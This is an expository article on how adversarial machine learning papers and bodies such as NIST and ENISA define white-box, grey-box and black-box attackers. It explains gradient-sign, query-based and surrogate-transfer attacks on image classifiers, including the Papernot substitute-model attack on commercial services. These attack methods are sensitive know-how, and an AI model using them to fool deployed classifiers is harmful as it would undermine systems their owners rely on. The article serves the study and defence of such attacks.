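# Inconsistent and mislabelled claims about attacker knowledge in adversarial machine learning papers

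## What an attacker can know about a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs by kind of animal or software into harmful and harmless. A researcher who attacks a classifier, the *target model*, must decide what information and access the imagined attacker has. The attacker might have a full copy of the model, some of its training data, or only a web page that takes a photograph and returns a label. The *threat model* is the statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Researchers usually reduce the part about knowledge to one of three labels: white-box, grey-box or black-box.

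The labels have no agreed meaning. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the notes to a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) observed that researchers use "black box" inconsistently and asked them to specify how much access they allow the attacker. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made the same complaint about threat-model terms in general.

### Adversarial examples and the loss gradient

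An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Goodfellow stresses that it need not be a slightly altered copy of an ordinary input, though in most image research it is, because a slight alteration leaves the correct answer beyond dispute. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, put the altered photograph in a different class.

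So slight a change works because of its direction. Training adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) to lower the *loss*, which measures how far the model's output lies from the correct answer. The attacker does the reverse, holding the parameters still and changing the image so that the loss goes up. The *loss gradient* with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction and the rate at which the loss moves when that pixel gets a little brighter. The attack on GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the directions:

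η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The attacker chooses the step size ε and adds the result η to the image, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In a linear model with n pixels and weights of average size m, a gradient-sign step of size ε changes the output by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the difference that direction makes using a logistic regression classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong, and 99% wrong after a gradient-sign step of 0.25, on a scale where blank paper is 0 and ink is 1.

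An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient exactly by back-propagation, the procedure used to train neural networks. Other attackers need a substitute for the exact gradient.

### Surrogate models and queries

One option is to attack a *surrogate model*, which is a model that the attacker owns and attacks in place of the target. Some researchers call it a substitute. A *transfer attack* is an attack built on a surrogate and then tried on the target. For example, Goodfellow shows two logistic regressions that end up with similar weights after training on different subsets of the 3s and 7s. An attacker who owns one of them can compute its gradient, alter a 3 until that model labels it a 7, and submit the altered image to the other model, which has a fair chance of labelling it a 7 too.

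The attack has only a fair chance of transferring because, as Goodfellow puts it, an attacker who trains on separate data relies somewhat on luck. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that transfer depends partly on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. Anything that makes the two models more alike, such as shared training data, is therefore a resource for the attacker.

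The other option is to ask the target. A *query attack* sends inputs to the target and uses the answers to improve the next input. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. The attacker brightens one pixel a little and the score drops to 0.89, then darkens it and the score rises to 0.91. The attacker now knows which way to push that pixel without having seen a single parameter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, turned this into a full attack. If f(x) is the score and v the direction of the change, then

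( f(x + hv) − f(x − hv) ) / 2h

approximates the gradient along v when h is small. The price is two queries per pixel value. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier with 268,203 input values, one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and so ZOO updates a few values at a time. The method also needs the score. A target that returns only the word "cat" gives the same answer to both test images unless one of them happens to cross into another class.

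Many attacks use both surrogate models and queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, calls these hybrid attacks. A typical one uses surrogates to choose a good starting image, then uses queries to complete the attack.

### Writing down what the attacker knows

Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, a tuple:

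κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, which for the digit classifier is the labelled images of 3s and 7s. X is the set of input features, which for images are the pixel values. The symbol f stands for the learning algorithm and the loss it minimises (logistic regression, in the example), and w stands for the trained parameters, one weight per pixel plus a constant.

A hat over a letter marks a substitute. An attacker who lacks the training data but has gathered similar data holds D̂, and one who has trained a surrogate model holds f̂ and ŵ. The white-box attacker has (D, X, f, w), and the attacker whom Demontis and colleagues call black-box has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

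The X in that second tuple has no hat because this attacker knows the target's input features. These are easy to guess for an image classifier, since everyone knows it reads pixels, but knowing them can be very useful against a malware detector. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that inserting code that never runs achieves nothing against a detector that monitors what a program does while it runs. They argue that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that it was trained on animal pictures. Even their "zero-knowledge" attacker therefore gets the tuple (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with a stand-in for every component.

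The tuple leaves out two things that can decide whether an attack works. One is knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that its designers had retrained to flag adversarial images. The classifier caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who did not know about the retraining. An attacker who knew about it and had the new parameters succeeded every time, with about 10% more distortion. Treating the defence as part of f and w would leave no obvious place in the notation for an attacker who knows everything about the undefended classifier but nothing about the detector added to it.

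The other omission is the form of the target's answers. A target may return confidence scores for every class (*score access*), scores for the top few classes, or only its final decision (*label-only access*), and some targets give the attacker no answers. Demontis and colleagues address this outside the tuple, in a sentence that rules out queries. The form of the answers deserves its own entry, because two attackers with the same tuple can have very different success rates. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks with full score access almost always succeed.

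### The everyday meaning of the labels

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows only some of this. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Official definitions, such as those from the US standards agency NIST (2025), follow this outline but differ in the details.

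Three labels cannot specify which of the six items an attacker knows. Chen and colleagues thought "white-box" was clear enough but noted that the meaning of "black-box" varies with what the attacker can do. Some researchers use it for an attacker who may query the target freely. Others use it for a very different threat, an attacker who may not query the target at all, and Chen and colleagues proposed the name "no-box" for that setting.

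### Three faults

Complaints about the labels tend to run together three different faults. In a case of *conflicting definitions*, two sources give one label different meanings. An invented example:

Team A and Team B run the same attack, training a surrogate on photographs similar to the target's training data, but Team A calls it black-box and Team B calls it grey-box.

Neither team has made a mistake, but a reader who compares the two results by their labels will be misled. Published examples are easy to find. Demontis and colleagues label the tuple (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) black-box. Biggio and Roli had labelled the same tuple grey-box a year earlier, although both also co-wrote the later paper. In the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), grey-box can even cover an attacker who has the parameters and the training data and lacks only knowledge of the defence.

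An *unstated resource* is something the attack uses that the label does not reveal, even though the label fits:

A team defines black-box as "no access to the target's parameters", and its attacker has no such access. However, the attacker does have the target's training data, and trains a surrogate on the same 50,000 photographs.

The team has told the truth, and may well describe the photographs openly in its experimental section, but nobody who reads "black-box attack" in the abstract would guess that the attack depends on them. To measure how much this matters, researchers can run the attack again without the resource and see how far the *attack success rate* falls, meaning the share of attempts that make the target err as the attacker wants. Sometimes it may barely fall. For training data there is reason to expect a real drop, since Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks can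 lose much of their success once the attacker's data no longer closely overlaps with the target's.

Then there is the *false claim*, which contradicts the paper's own definition:

A team writes that its black-box attacker sees only the target model's final label, but step 3 of the attack subtracts one of the target's confidence scores from another, so the attacker must see those scores too.

A reader can establish this fault from a single paper by comparing its definition with its algorithm. It is the most serious of the three faults, and also the easiest to allege wrongly. Someone who applied Biggio and Roli's definitions to Demontis and colleagues' paper might accuse them of a false claim. That would be wrong, because Demontis and colleagues define black-box, list the features as known, and keep to that definition.

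### What depends on the label

Readers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" to judge which systems are at risk. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders can access in their systems. Outsiders had no access to the model in 75.5% of cases and no access to the training data in 71.6%. The access needed for a white-box attack with altered inputs was reported by 4.1% of respondents, and the access needed for the black-box version by 34.6%. Calling such an attack black-box rather than white-box therefore makes about eight times as many systems seem exposed.

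If the black-box attack also needs the target's own training data, far fewer targets may be exposed to it. In the same survey, 4.7% of respondents let outsiders both see the training data and submit inputs, only slightly more than the share exposed to the white-box attack. This figure is rough, because a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one question about access, and an attacker may get by with similar data from elsewhere. Still, the unstated need for training data could account for most of the apparent difference in risk between the two attacks.

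Fair comparison between attacks also depends on the label. In one experimental set-up, the Square Attack, a query attack that uses confidence scores, needed 2,317 queries on average. ODS-RGF needed 1,242, so it looked like the better attack. But ODS-RGF also uses surrogate models, and the Square Attack does not. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, trying a transfer attack first and querying only if it failed. The average fell to 117 queries, and every attempt succeeded. Both attacks were already classed as black-box, so the label did not show that the original comparison was unfair.

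A defence's threat model determines what its designers may claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, a team might announce a defence against "black-box attacks" without specifying what the attacker knows. If a critic then breaks the defence with a surrogate trained on the target's data, the team can reply that the attack was never black-box, and no experiment can settle the dispute. A critic's attack must also stay within the limits the defenders stated to count as a break.

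Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography: a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only small things that are easy to replace, such as a key. They add that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. They consider it a bare minimum to withstand an *unaware attacker*, one who does not know that a defence is present, and ask instead for *adaptive attacks*, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common in practice. That seems reasonable for a company with a limited budget, but it makes the defence depend on how well the threat model describes what the attacker lacks. The label "black-box" is not enough for this,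 because it does not specify whether the attacker has the training data.

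## How NIST, ENISA and academic surveys define the labels

The sources a researcher might consult to label an attack contradict one another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published definitions since 2019, but its documents also contradict themselves. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses some of the same words in its catalogue of threats, and academic surveys usually define the labels before sorting attacks. The clearest way to show the contradictions is to apply each source's terms to the same two attacks.

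### Two attacks to classify

Both attacks target one company's classifier of animal photographs. In each, the attacker wants to alter a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog but no person notices the change.

In attack A, the attacker trains a surrogate model on labelled photographs from the same source that the company used, but none of the company's own pictures. The two collections are *identically distributed*, meaning they differ only by chance. The attacker alters the cat photograph until the surrogate classifies it as a dog, then submits it to the company's classifier. The attacker sends the classifier no queries before this submission. In the notation of Demontis and colleagues, this attacker has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

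Attack B uses the company's own model. The company has published the trained weights, the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections) and a description of the training method, but not the training photographs. The attacker downloads the model, computes the exact loss gradient and uses it to alter the cat photograph. Anyone who attacks a model with published weights is in roughly this position. The tuple is (D̂, X, f, w), although the attack doesn't need D̂, because the only photograph it uses is the one of the cat.

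Attack B is as strong as the same attack by somebody with complete knowledge, even though the attacker lacks the training data. The gradient in the fast gradient sign method, ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y), depends on the parameters, the image and its correct label. The training photographs shaped the parameters, but an attacker who already has the parameters doesn't need the photographs to calculate the gradient. Attack A, however, works only if the altered photograph happens to transfer. Ideally, the labels would distinguish between the two attacks.

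### NIST's definitions of 2025

NIST's latest finished definitions are in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide that NIST hopes will give later standards a common language. It covers several families of attack, including *evasion*, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model, and *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training. Attacks A and B are evasion attacks.

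Vassilev and colleagues define the labels in their general section on attacker knowledge (2.1.4). Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of passes over the data). The definition also covers adaptive attacks. Their black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" about the system. Such an attacker might be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how the developer trained it. Everything in between is grey-box. For example, a grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Another might have data distributed identically to the training data and know which features the model uses.

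Both attacks are grey-box by these definitions. Attack A matches the example about identically distributed data, since it is common knowledge that an image classifier takes pixels as input, and attack B matches the example about parameters without training data. A reader who sees "grey-box" in a paper that follows section 2.1.4 therefore cannot tell whether the attacker computed the exact gradient or relied on adversarial examples transferring from another model.

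Both labels change a few pages later. In section 2.2, the overview of evasion, Vassilev and colleagues list transfer from a different model as one way to create adversarial examples in black-box settings, which makes attack A black-box. In section 2.2.1, they say that a white-box evasion attacker has "full knowledge of the model architecture and parameters". The attacker in B has exactly that, so attack B is white-box. They refer the reader back to section 2.1.4 for details, but the definition there also includes knowledge of the training data, and that section gives attack B's situation as an example of grey-box.

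Section 2.2.2, on black-box evasion, does not fit attack A either. The attacker there has no prior knowledge of the architecture or the training data but can query the model, whereas attack A depends on data and sends no queries. Vassilev and colleagues name two main classes of black-box evasion attack, those that use confidence scores and those that use only the final label. They write that the main difficulty is keeping the number of queries low, and that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. Section 2.2.3 covers transfer attacks separately, as a method for "restrictive threat models", and gives the attacker no label. Its examples include surrogates trained on the target's answers, as in the attack of Papernot and colleagues, and groups of surrogates whose owners never query the target.

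NIST gives types of attack identification numbers so that people can refer to them precisely. Black-box evasion has its own number, while white-box evasion, grey-box evasion and transfer attacks come under the general number for evasion. Someone entering attack A in a database of incidents would have to choose between the two numbers, and could cite section 2.1.4 for one and section 2.2 for the other.

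In the chapter on poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues go back to calling transfer grey-box. They describe transfer from a surrogate as the most popular grey-box method for poisoning that degrades a whole model. One of the two works they cite for this is by Demontis and colleagues, who classify an attacker with a surrogate as black-box. The white-box poisoner knows the training algorithm, the features, the training data and the model, which is the full tuple (D, X, f, w).

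The difference between evasion and poisoning probably explains the trouble over attack B. A poisoner adds bad examples to the training data and wants to predict what the model will learn from the good and bad examples together, so the good examples matter a great deal. An evasion attacker can ignore them because the model has already been trained. A definition that covers both attacks therefore has to mention the training data, but specialists in evasion leave it out when they describe their own attacks.

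"Black-box" can also cause confusion because it can mean a form of access as well as a level of knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks that make a model waste energy and time require only "black-box access", by which they mean permission to send queries. They list query access among the attacker's *capabilities*, alongside such powers as control over the training data, and cover knowledge in a different section. Yet they also include query access in their definition of the black-box attacker. An attacker can fit one meaning without fitting the other. In the chapter on poisoning, an attacker who puts wrongly labelled examples into the training data is black-box because this requires no knowledge of the model, but the same attacker has a power over the training that the attackers in A and B lack.

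The label also affects how realistic an attack sounds. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and they describe the assumptions behind white-box attacks as very strong. The reverse is true of the two test attacks, because anybody can download published weights, while photographs from the same source as a company's private collection may be hard to get. An author who labels attack A black-box, as section 2.2 allows, can cite NIST to call it practical without explaining where the attacker got the photographs.

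The glossary has no entry for any of the three labels. NIST reserves it for terms that the main text leaves unexplained, which is sensible if the main text explains each term once.

### Older and newer NIST editions

NIST first tried to define the labels in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The document was still a draft when NIST withdrew it in March 2023 in favour of the present series. For more than three years, it was the text to consult for NIST's view of the labels, and Tabassi and colleagues intended it partly for researchers who wanted standard terms for their own papers.

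Tabassi and colleagues, in their section on knowledge, define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model except samples of the training data or input-output pairs collected by querying it. Attack A is black-box by this definition, since its attacker holds photographs that resemble the company's and the definition would allow even some of the company's own. Attack B is grey-box, because they list parameter values under grey-box and require a white-box attacker to have complete knowledge of the architecture, parameters, methods and data.

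Under the glossary of the same draft, attack A moves from black-box to grey-box and attack B from grey-box to white-box. The glossary's grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the "type of features, or type of training data", and the attacker in A knows both. Its white-box attacker knows the parameters, the architecture and the training method, "and in some cases its training data as well", which describes the attacker in B. Attack A could arguably still count as black-box, because the glossary also lets a black-box attacker use "context or historical information", and photographs from the same source might count as context. It is hard to think of a similar argument for keeping attack B in the grey-box category.

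The mismatch between the labels may come from how Tabassi and colleagues compiled the glossary. They read more than a dozen surveys, and where definitions varied they gave priority to those that were recent, general and in common use. They cite only Biggio and Roli for the full definition of white-box, and three other surveys for black-box. This is a reasonable way to define one term, but the three labels are supposed to divide a single range of attacker knowledge. Definitions of black-box and grey-box taken from different surveys may overlap or leave a gap between them.

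The draft also lists samples of the training data under black-box and "training data" under grey-box, without specifying how many samples separate the two. Suppose the company trained its classifier on 50,000 photographs. An attacker with 1,000 of them is presumably black-box and one with all 50,000 grey-box, but a researcher could defend either label for an attacker with 25,000.

The next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), has almost the same section on knowledge as the 2025 edition, so both attacks are grey-box under that section. Two changes to the evasion chapter between these editions affect the test attacks. One concerns transfer, which both editions list as a black-box method. In the 2024 edition, the attacker generates the adversarial examples on "a different model architecture". Read literally, that makes attack A black-box only if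 the surrogate's architecture differs from the target's. In 2025 the phrase became "a different model", which also covers an attacker who copies the target's architecture. Copying it makes the surrogate more like the target, which can help the attack to transfer.

The other change concerns attack B. The 2025 version added a sentence that equates white-box knowledge with architecture and parameters, which made an implicit contradiction explicit. In 2024 the section on white-box evasion had no definition of its own. It described early attackers who could inspect the whole model and compute gradients, which only suggests that attack B belongs there.

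On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, but it still sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

Agentic systems make the definitions harder to write. In the 2024 and 2025 editions of the NIST report, the three labels appear in the part on predictive AI, such as classifiers. The part on generative AI, such as chatbots, has headings for the attacker's goals and capabilities but none for the attacker's knowledge. An attacker may or may not know an agent's system prompt or which tools it can use, and a definition based on training data, architecture and hyperparameters covers neither.

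### ENISA's catalogue of threats

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is mainly for project teams that want to know which security measures to take, and it mentions the labels only in passing. ENISA's staff and advisers reviewed more than 200 documents and listed threats, the vulnerabilities that make each threat possible, and measures against them.

ENISA lists a single sub-threat under evasion, adversarial examples "crafted in white or grey box conditions", and gives the fast gradient sign method as an example. The attacker has access to information such as the model or its parameters and can use it to build adversarial examples directly. Attack B clearly belongs here, but ENISA's list can't be used to decide whether it is white-box or grey-box, because the two share one entry.

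The list has no corresponding entry for black-box evasion. The closest is a separate threat that ENISA calls *oracle*, in which the attacker sends the model a series of carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. ENISA notes that this can prepare for evasion or poisoning. A query attack such as ZOO, which estimates the gradient from confidence scores, would therefore be an oracle attack followed by an evasion attack under ENISA's scheme, but simply black-box evasion under NIST's. Attack A is not an oracle attack, because it sends no queries, and its attacker has no inside information about the target. It therefore falls under the general heading of evasion, without a label.

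This arrangement works quite well for a project team. ENISA names two vulnerabilities behind the white-or-grey-box sub-threat: too much information about the model is available, or the model's outputs reveal too much. The team can address both by revealing less, without deciding whether the attacker is white-box or grey-box. ENISA also advises teams to consider how widely others use or share their model's design, which is good advice for a company that might face attack B.

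ENISA's list is less useful to researchers who want to compare attacks. Its entry about outputs also conflicts with NIST's scheme if "too much information" in the outputs includes confidence scores. ENISA would then be treating access to scores as enabling white-box or grey-box attacks, while Vassilev and colleagues make attacks that rely on confidence scores one of the two main classes of *black-box* evasion.

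### Academic surveys

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a 2018 survey by Chakraborty and colleagues, was one of the five primary sources for NIST's 2019 draft. It divides black-box attackers into three kinds. Exactly as in attack A, the *non-adaptive* attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data, trains a surrogate on it, and does not query the target. The *adaptive* attacker knows nothing about the training but can send chosen inputs to the target and see the outputs. The *strict* attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs.

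This is more informative than "black-box" alone, provided that authors keep the adjective. If they drop it, the label covers both an attacker who has data but no answers from the model and one who has answers but no data. "Adaptive" is also ambiguous. Here it means that the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, but in work on defences, an adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence. An attacker can easily be adaptive in one sense and not in the other.

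Chakraborty and colleagues treat attack B much as the specialists in evasion do. Their white-box attacker knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the trained parameters, and has access to the distribution of the training data, but does not need the training set itself. Attack B is white-box by this definition if its attacker could gather similar photographs, which is fairly easy for pictures of animals.

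By Biggio and Roli's definitions, the attacker in A is grey-box because it knows the features, and an attacker who had to guess them would be black-box. Everybody knows the features of an image classifier, so the label there depends on whether the author counts that knowledge. This may be part of the reason Demontis and colleagues could call the same attacker black-box.

Under Biggio and Roli's definitions, attack B is grey-box by elimination, because its attacker has three of the four items in the tuple and lacks only the training data. Demontis and colleagues define only the two attackers they need for their experiments and do not set out to classify every attack. Attack B matches neither attacker, so their definitions cannot be applied to a model with published weights.

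Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using other terms. Attack A fits Chen and colleagues' "no-box" category, which covers attackers who may not query the target, but NIST's definitions have no such category. "Zero-knowledge" has two meanings. The 2019 glossary, following Biggio and Roli, gives it as a synonym for black-box, while Carlini and Wagner use it for an attacker who is unaware of a defence but may know everything about the undefended classifier. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether the attacker has the original model's parameters.

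### The two attacks in one table

| Source | Attack A: surrogate from similar data, no queries | Attack B: published weights, no training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tabassi and colleagues, 2019, section on knowledge | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Tabassi and colleagues, 2019, glossary | Grey-box | White-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2024, section on knowledge | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2024, chapter on evasion | Black-box, if the surrogate's architecture differs | White-box, by implication |
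| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, section on knowledge | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, chapter on evasion | Black-box | White-box |
| ENISA, 2021 | Evasion, no label | "White or grey box" |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018 | Black-box, non-adaptive | White-box, if similar data is available |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | Grey-box | Grey-box, by elimination |
| Demontis and colleagues, 2018 | Black-box | Neither |

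Attack A is black-box in five rows and grey-box in four. Attack B is split evenly between white-box and grey-box, except for two rows that don't settle on either. The sources disagree only about where grey-box begins and ends. None of them calls attack A white-box or attack B black-box, so a reader who sees either of those labels can still rule out one of the two attacks.

That makes "grey-box" the least useful of the three words. Under NIST's general definitions and Biggio and Roli's, both attacks would be grey-box, even though one attacker has the exact gradient and the other has only a surrogate. A researcher who reports that a defence withstood "grey-box attacks" could have tested it against either, and withstanding attack B would be much more impressive.

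### What a common vocabulary would have to settle

The hardest thing to agree on is what counts as having the training data. The sources mention at least four degrees of access: knowing what type of data the developer used, having other data from the same distribution, having a sample of the actual training set, and having all of it. Each step up can make the surrogate more like the target. Tabassi and colleagues classified having a sample of the real data as black-box, while six years later Vassilev and colleagues classified having merely similar data as grey-box. Any threshold on this scale would be better than none if everybody used it.

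"Identically distributed" data is easy to arrange in an experiment, because the researcher can split one public dataset and give half to the target and half to the surrogate. An attacker outside the laboratory has to collect photographs separately, and they will differ from the company's in ways that nobody has measured. If both situations count as "similar data", readers cannot tell from the label that the experiment gave the attacker data that matches the target's more closely than a real attacker's would.

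Anyone defining "white-box" must also decide whether the attacker needs the training data. One solution is to define the label by what the attacker can compute. An evasion attacker would be white-box if they could calculate the exact gradient of the complete system, including its defences, and a poisoner would need the training data as well. The drawback is that the label would then mean different knowledge for different families of attack. The alternative is a fixed list that includes the training data, as in NIST's general definition, but attack B, an evasion attack, would then be grey-box even though more knowledge would not improve it. For evasion, the definition by computation seems clearly better, because most people who attack a published model already think of white-box access that way.

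Queries would be easier to deal with, because NIST's list of capabilities already separates query access from knowledge. A common vocabulary could leave queries out of the definition of black-box and require authors to state them separately. The list would need one refinement. Vassilev and colleagues define query access as receiving "labels or model confidences" without distinguishing the two, but the comparison by Suya and colleagues shows that the difference matters a great deal.

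NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, which ought to include any defence. An attacker who has every parameter of a classifier but doesn't know about the detector its owner added would then be grey-box, as would the attacker in A, who has no parameters at all. Many authors would call the first attacker white-box because they are thinking of the classifier. The simplest course is again to state separately what the attacker knows about the defence.

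A smaller problem is that transfer attacks involve two models, a substitute and the target, and the label can describe the attacker's knowledge of either. Vassilev and colleagues describe the procedure as generating white-box attacks on the substitute and transferring them to the target. Tabassi and colleagues write that the attacker can use the substitute "as a White Box". Both descriptions are correct, since the attacker knows everything about the substitute. But an author who follows this usage can call the same attack both "white-box" and "black-box" in the same paragraph. A rule that the label always refers to the target would remove the ambiguity.

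Even if NIST resolved these inconsistencies in its next edition, older papers would keep their existing labels. A 2020 paper could have cited NIST's draft to call attack A black-box, and a 2025 paper could have cited NIST's guide to call it grey-box. Anyone comparing their results needs to know which edition each paper followed, and preferably which section.

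## The substitute-model attack of Papernot and colleagues

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate model on labels they obtained from the target, then used it to fool classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attack did much to settle what researchers meant by "black-box", three years before NIST drafted its first definitions. The paper appeared at a security conference in 2017.

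Earlier attacks required either the target's architecture and parameters or a separate labelled training set. Papernot and colleagues wanted to do without both. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data and has no large dataset, but can submit any input and read the label that comes back. They called this setting black-box. They ruled out confidence scores on the grounds that attackers get access to labels more often, although labels reveal less about the model.

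### How the attack works

Suppose the target recognises handwritten digits. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture for the surrogate.
3. The attacker sends each image to the target and records the label.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate on the labelled images.
5. The attacker uses the surrogate to make new images, adds them to the set and goes back to step 3.
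6. After a few rounds, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submits them to the target.

Step 5 is the new idea. The attacker cannot ask about every possible image, because a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256⁷⁸⁴ versions. Papernot and colleagues first tried choosing queries with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble the inputs the target was built for. They then used this rule:

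S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sgn(J_F[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

S_ρ is the set of images in round ρ, and Õ(x) is the target's label for image x. F is the surrogate, and J_F is its *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each pixel. J_F[Õ(x)] is the row of that table for the target's label. If the target labelled an image as a 3, the attacker works out how the surrogate's output for "3" changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by λ in the direction that raises that output. In most experiments λ was 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last part of the formula keeps the old images in the set.

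The rule takes all its derivatives from the surrogate and uses the target only for labels. Papernot and colleagues wanted a surrogate whose class boundaries matched the target's, rather than an accurate digit classifier, so they chose queries in directions where the surrogate's output was changing.

Every image produces one new image, so the set doubles each round, and starting with n images requires n·2^ρ queries over ρ rounds. With 100 images, that is 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds gives a surrogate that agrees with the target more often. After the third round, making new images from a random selection of 400 instead of the whole set reduces the total for six rounds to 2,000 queries.

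### Results against the commercial services

The researchers uploaded the training images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and each service automatically trained a classifier on them. The researchers were therefore attacking their own models on commercial platforms, but they could not inspect the architecture or parameters. They then altered the 10,000 MNIST test images with a gradient-sign step of ε = 0.3 and counted how many the target misclassified.

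| Target | Starting images | Surrogate | Queries | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from the MNIST test set | Neural network | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn by hand | Neural network | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 from the MNIST test set | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 100 from the MNIST test set | Neural network | 800 | 87.44% |
| Google | 100 from the MNIST test set | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
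| Google | 100 from the MNIST test set | Neural network | 800 | 84.50% |

The 9,600 in the first row comes from the formula, which doubles 150 images six times. The paper gives only 6,400, which is correct for 100 images.

The 96.19% against Amazon was partly luck. Papernot and colleagues later learned from Amazon's documentation that its classifier was a logistic regression, the same type of model as their surrogate. Their neural-network surrogate reached 87.44% with the same number of queries, but after 6,400 queries it fooled Amazon's model 96.78% of the time and Google's 97.17%.

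The success rates also depend heavily on ε. An ε of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see, though Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits. When they attacked a model they had trained on their own machine, an ε of 0.5 fooled it 85.22% of the time and an ε of 0.25 only 22.35%. The label "black-box" doesn't cover ε, because the label describes what the attacker knows, while ε limits how much the attacker may change the image.

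### What the attacker had

In the attacks on the three services, the attacker had:

- the task, which was to sort images into ten digits;
- the input format, 28 by 28 greyscale pixels;
- a starting set of 100 or 150 images;
- the target's label for any image, hundreds or thousands of times.

Papernot and colleagues were strict about the last item. Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, and they threw the probabilities away.

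The attacker also knew that MetaMind's model was a neural network, because MetaMind sold deep learning as a service. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), a follow-up to the first paper, acknowledges this and points out that Amazon and Google did not promise a particular type of model.

Even the first two items help the attacker. Papernot and colleagues concede that the attacker must have "some partial knowledge" of the target's input and output, and they use it to choose the surrogate's architecture. An attacker who knows that the inputs are images will pick a convolutional network, which is designed to detect local patterns of pixels. To test how much this matters, the researchers attacked their own target with nine surrogates, using a step of 0.4. A surrogate with exactly the target's architecture fooled it 75.74% of the time. Five other convolutional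 surrogates fooled it between 61% and 66% of the time, and the three without convolutional layers between 43% and 55%. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited, and it did shrink when they allowed larger changes to the images. Still, knowing that the input was an image raised the success rate by at least several percentage points, and knowing the exact architecture would have added about ten more.

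### Test images and hand-drawn digits

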